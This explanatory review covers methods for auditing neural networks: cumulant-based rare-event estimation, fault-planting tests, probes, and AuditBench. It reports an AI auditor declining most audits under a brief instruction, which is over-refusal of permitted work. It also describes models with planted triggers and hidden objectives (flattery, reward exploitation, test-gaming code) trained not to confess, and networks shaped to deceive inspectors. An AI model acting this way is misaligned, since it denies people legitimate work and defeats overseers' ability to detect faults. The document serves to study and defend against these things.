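In May 2026, ARC published a case in which this method takes fewer operations than sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with $n$ units in every layer, random weights and normally distributed inputs. It proves that for a typical squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, its best algorithm takes on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations, while sampling takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

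The theorem holds on average over the random weights, for a fixed number of layers and a squared error no larger than about $1/n^2$. It covers polynomial activation functions, although the experiments mostly used ReLU.

Width helps because each unit adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, which makes its input close to normally distributed. For a network of width $n$, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ reduces the squared error to about $1/n^K$. But for a layer of 256 units, the table of second-order cumulants has 65,536 entries and the third-order table has 16.8 million, so Wu and colleagues store the higher orders in a compressed form. They also take special care with cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, such as variances, because these don't shrink as the network gets wider. Without this and a related correction, the error stopped falling as width increased.

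In experiments on networks of width 256, the best versions of the algorithm needed about 1,000 times fewer operations than sampling with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times fewer with four, though in some cases the saving was greater. With eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because the researchers haven't optimised them for real hardware.

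The results for rare events matter more to an inspector. Wu and colleagues used an algorithm to estimate the probability that a unit's input exceeds a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 1 in 570,000.

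### Why trained networks are harder

Training can create structure that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose twenty units each output 1 or −1, and training makes their product always 1, although any nineteen of them are independent. Every cumulant that involves between two and nineteen different units is then zero, and only the twentieth-order one reveals the pattern. A method that stops at the third or fourth order would treat all twenty units as independent. Such a pattern is extremely unlikely in a wide network with random weights.

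ARC hopes to solve this with "advice" that changes at each training step and identifies which higher-order relationships matter. When it announced the principle in 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained. The open challenge to estimate the accuracy of ARC's trained 432-parameter network is a small version of the same problem.

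The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, reports that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice. Another problem is that nobody has a formula for the distribution of inputs, such as the messages people send to a chatbot. The researcher thinks it is acceptable to learn that distribution from samples because nobody has optimised it to deceive an inspector, whereas training might have optimised the network to do so.

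The account also explains why the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing practical beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, analysing its weights would not help. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it forms, which an outside inspector who receives only the finished weights could not do.

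### What each standard would certify

| Method | Result | Where it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | A certain lower bound on accuracy | All inputs to a small trained network | Loose bounds when errors compound |
| Verified circuit | A certain limit on the difference between circuit and network | Small regions around chosen inputs | No guarantee elsewhere |
| Cumulant propagation | An estimate of an average or a probability | Normally distributed inputs to wide random networks | No guarantee for any individual network |
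| Random sampling | An estimate with a known margin of error | Any network the inspector can run on representative inputs | Misses rare events |

An example adapted from ARC shows how much the two standards can differ. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and the inspector knows that each one holds on one input in a million. The catastrophe can't be more common than any of its conditions, so the inspector can prove that its probability is at most $10^{-6}$. Without further information, no proof can guarantee a lower probability, because the three conditions might always occur together. If they are independent, the probability is $10^{-18}$, a trillion times smaller. Checking that figure by sampling would take around $10^{18}$ runs.

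Under the guarantee, a company that handles a billion requests a day would have to plan for up to 1,000 catastrophes a day, whereas under the estimate it would expect one in about three million years. The estimate relies on evidence that the three conditions are independent. If whoever built the network arranged for them to coincide, the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion, though the guarantee still holds.

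## Which summaries help auditors find faults?

Auditors can use a proof or an estimate to answer a precise question, such as how often a network produces a dangerous output. Many auditors don't have such a question yet. They have a network that may contain a fault, and they want a summary that helps them find it sooner than ordinary testing would. A faithful summary doesn't necessarily do this. For example, an exact list of 7,423 linear pieces may contain the fault without making it any easier to find.

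### Planting a fault

To test whether a summary helps, experimenters can plant a fault in a network, give the summary to an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is, and ask the auditor to find it. The auditor needs a fixed budget of time, queries or computation, because an unlimited budget would hide the differences between methods. A second auditor with a similar budget should only query the network, for comparison. Some of the networks should have no planted fault, because otherwise an auditor who always reports a fault would get a perfect score.

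Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, ran a test that meets most of these conditions. They trained small ReLU networks, most with 433 parameters, to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network should send a request to a physicist if any of four rules applies, and otherwise to automated planning. They planted faults in 18 networks. In 12 of them, one rule never applied on its own in the training data, so the network learned to ignore it. In three, the threshold for the spinal cord dose was off by 3 gray. The other three had a hidden trigger that made them overlook a missing anatomical structure if the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

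The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which received the rules and the weights but couldn't run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks, missing two triggers. To rule out lucky guesses, Nusrat and Nusrat also gave it the rules without the weights. In all three attempts, it picked the same rule as the most likely fault and predicted the wrong kind of error.

Much simpler summaries of the weights found the same faults, apart from the trigger. For each rule, Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the size of the first-layer weights on the inputs specific to that rule. The rule with the smallest average was the ignored one in all 12 networks. For the shifted threshold, they looked at single units that compare the dose limit in the request with the lowest achievable dose. Doses enter the network in tens of gray, so such a unit receives

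$$\frac{w}{10}\,(\text{lowest achievable dose}-\text{limit})+b$$

and switches on when the difference exceeds $-10b/w$ gray. In the three faulty networks, the earliest such unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 gray. In every other network that had one, it switched on at 0.03 or less. But Nusrat and Nusrat chose both statistics knowing what kind of fault to look for, which an auditor wouldn't know.

Querying worked about as well as reading the weights. With at most 150 test requests, Claude found the fault in all five queried networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, and in one of the three with a trigger. Each audit took two to three minutes, while reading the weights could take tens of minutes. Because the rules can be written as code, a program could also check all 21 networks in the main test against them on about 400,000 requests. This took 0.4 seconds and separated every faulty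 network from every healthy one.

Claude had more trouble with the five healthy networks it examined. It cleared two, cleared a third only tentatively after its time ran out, raised a false alarm about the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Its proposed repair for the nonexistent fault made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this trouble with healthy networks the most important result for clinical use, because a hospital needs an auditor who can say that a model is safe.

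### Comparing scores with outcomes

Auditors of real scoring models rarely have the correct rules as code, and may not even be able to query the model. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that needs only a table of past cases, with the model's score and the actual outcome for each. The method fits one additive model to the scores and another to the outcomes. Because both have the same form, an auditor can compare their curves input by input.

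The first check of the method used models whose workings were partly known. The Chicago police had released data with 16 features and said that their risk score used only eight. The additive model fitted to the scores gave weight only to those eight.

Tan and colleagues then applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The comparison suggested that COMPAS assigns women more risk than the outcomes warrant, and men less. Every surrogate they tried had a typical error of at least about 2 points on a 10-point scale when predicting the scores. The two additive models also tended to make large errors on the same people, which suggests that COMPAS uses information missing from the data. Because they didn't know the right answer, they could offer possible explanations for the differences but couldn't confirm a fault.

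Describing a tabular model with fewer inputs makes it easier to read but can reduce accuracy. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, ranked the inputs of classifiers that detect attacks on computer networks, removed the lowest-ranked ones and trained new classifiers on the rest. When they used a variant of SHAP for the ranking, removing 85.3% of the inputs lowered weighted F1, a score that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, by 0.68 percentage points. With a variant of LIME, removing 84.3% lowered it by 4.27 points. These scores measure how well the new classifiers detect attacks, not how closely they agree with the original ones.

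### Running code or seeing the weights

In Nusrat and Nusrat's experiment, Claude had to do all its arithmetic in text. Liu and Yang tested how much this restriction matters in *Computation, not weight access* (2026). They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict death within a month. The networks used tanh, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU. Most had ten clinical inputs and ten invented laboratory values, $l_1$ to $l_{10}$, which nobody could interpret from medical knowledge.

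Some networks had a planted threshold, which added $0.9\max(l_3-6,\,0)$ to the network's output, the log-odds of death. Others had a planted interaction, which raised the risk only if $l_5$ and $l_8$ were both high. A third group had neither.

The main auditor was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model. Its first task was to read the network and write a surrogate made of linear terms, products of inputs, and hinges ($\max(x-c,\,0)$). To test whether the surrogate captured the threshold, Liu and Yang took the effect of raising $l_3$ from 5 to 9 and subtracted the effect of raising it from 1 to 5. The planted term gives $2.7-0=2.7$, while any linear surrogate gives 0, however well it fits on average. A surrogate passed if its result had the right sign and was at least half as large as the network's.

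The table shows how many runs passed. In the second column, Astra saw the weights but had no tools. In the other two, it could run code, with access to the weights in one and only to the network's predictions in the other.

| Weights in the network | No code, weights | Code, weights | Code, predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
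| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With code, the surrogates had an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.98 at every size, and Astra raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. Without code, the $R^2$ fell as low as 0.33 on the networks with 3,457 weights and a planted relationship. In the failed runs, Astra wrote that it couldn't do the calculations it had planned and gave the gradient for one average patient instead. The gradient was correct, but it described the network poorly elsewhere.

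The title refers to the last two columns. Once Astra could run code, seeing the weights brought no measurable benefit. In Nusrat and Nusrat's study, querying and reading the weights found the same number of faults on the networks where Claude tried both, although Liu and Yang say querying did worse. But the result probably depends on the kind of fault. Liu and Yang didn't test a narrow trigger, and the relationships they planted are smooth, involve only one or two inputs and affect many patients, so ordinary queries can reveal them.

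For their second task, an audit, Liu and Yang trained a network of 209 weights on data that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, which made it underestimate that group's risk. With code, Astra identified the group almost exactly in all six runs, whether or not it could see the weights. It found the group by fitting an additive surrogate and searching for patients whose predicted risk differed from the surrogate's. A simple script found nearly the same group in under a second, with an age limit of 70 instead of 65, but Liu and Yang had designed its search knowing what form the fault took. On a network without the fault, Astra raised a false alarm in one of six runs.

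The third task, repair, does require the weights, and Astra did worst at it. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. Working without code, it added 0.8 for every patient in three runs. A continuous network can't jump at age 65, so its error must be at least 0.8 for some patients near that age. Adding 0.8 for everyone keeps the largest error to this minimum but leaves the bias between the groups unchanged. With code and a stated tolerance, Astra raised the group's log-odds by nearly 1.5 but also changed other patients' by 0.2 on average. A script that ran in 0.2 seconds did slightly better.

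The wording of the instructions also affected how often Astra refused. With a one-sentence system instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audits and repairs, often on the grounds that the task was not defined precisely enough. When Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none of 24. Counting refusals as missed faults would have made Astra's caution look like inability.

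### What more access, data and compute add

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied all three resources together. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. With the least access, the probe received only the final answer, and greater access added output scores and then hidden layers. More data meant more queries or transcripts, and more compute meant a larger probe.

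| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap (average error) | 0.01 to 0.03 lower | 0.04 to 0.10 lower | 0.02 to 0.10 lower |
| Detecting manipulated answers (AUC) | about 0.19 higher | Helps up to about 100 queries | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies (AUC) | 0.13 higher with one hidden layer, then at most 0.01 per layer | 0.17 higher without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 higher |

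(The data figures for the fairness gap are for probes with at least 10,000 parameters.)

A fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, so the outputs contain the information needed to measure it. In the manipulation task, the developer sometimes reports the classifier's answer to a different input. A yes-or-no answer alone can't reveal this, and probes given only that answer did no better than chance. Hidden layers helped because they contain more information about which input the classifier received.

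To test lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. But on kinds of lies absent from the training examples, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. More training data often made this worse, probably because the probe learned details specific to one kind of lie. The charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so their absolute scores are probably too high.

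These results are compatible with Liu and Yang's. Access to a network's internals helps most when the network's answers don't contain the evidence the auditor needs. A probe can supply that evidence, but only if someone knows what to train it to detect, so it can't replace a search for an unknown fault.

### Language models with planted behaviours

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes how four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit its training reward and hide this aim. Three teams found the hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model didn't. With so few teams, this is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. The test also can't be repeated with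 people who have learned the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an audit without remembering earlier attempts. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, in Llama 3.3 70B. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. In each audit, Haiku wrote up to about 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model with each tool.

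| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

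The three best tools only query the model. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts. When Haiku used the same three techniques without the second model's prompts, it succeeded no more often than with ordinary chat.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or change the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. The models that were easiest to audit were trained on documents describing the behaviour, and then on example replies that didn't confess to it. On these models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models whose training also penalised confessions directly, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

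An average can hide successes on individual models. On one model that opposed AI regulation, Haiku found the behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone, but in eight with sparse autoencoders, whose features pointed to AI governance. With two of the tools that had varied prompts, it found the behaviour in 15 audits each.

A tool that finds evidence does not necessarily help the auditor who uses it. One planted behaviour was writing code that passes only the tests it will face. The autoencoder gave a strong clue, features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for this behaviour. Tools can also distract the auditor. After reading Petri's summaries, Haiku questioned the model only about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of these audits it pursued ideas taken from Petri. Haiku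 also left some tools unused, never trying plain-text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

These results may understate what a better auditor could do with the same tools, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of these problems to shrink as auditors improve, but they also warn that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training. All 56 models had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. The benchmark did not include the Jacobian lens, whose most systematic tests relied on researchers who already knew what was wrong.

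### Evidence by type of model

For small tabular models, the evidence is strongest for additive surrogates, provided the auditor also searches for cases the surrogates fail to explain. These surrogates need only query access to the model. Astra's runs with code in the reading task took a median of 13 minutes, while a script takes less than a second if someone already knows what kind of fault to look for. If the correct rules exist as code, testing the model against them directly is faster and more reliable.

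The evidence for ReLU networks stops at 4,801 parameters, the size of the largest network that Nusrat and Nusrat audited. The average weight on each rule's inputs still identified the ignored rule in that network. Calculating it takes almost no computation, but someone has to choose the right statistic. None of these studies tested whether a list of linear pieces or a verified circuit helps an auditor find an unknown fault. For mid-sized ReLU networks, there is therefore evidence that such summaries are accurate, but not that they are useful in audits.

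For large language models, the evidence is better for varied prompts than for any summary of the internals. Using varied prompts requires a second model and many more samples from the model under audit. Sparse autoencoders helped with some behaviours, but Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the autoencoders' output in several stages before Haiku could use it. For detecting a known kind of lie, a probe on one hidden layer takes fewer resources and needs about 100 labelled transcripts.
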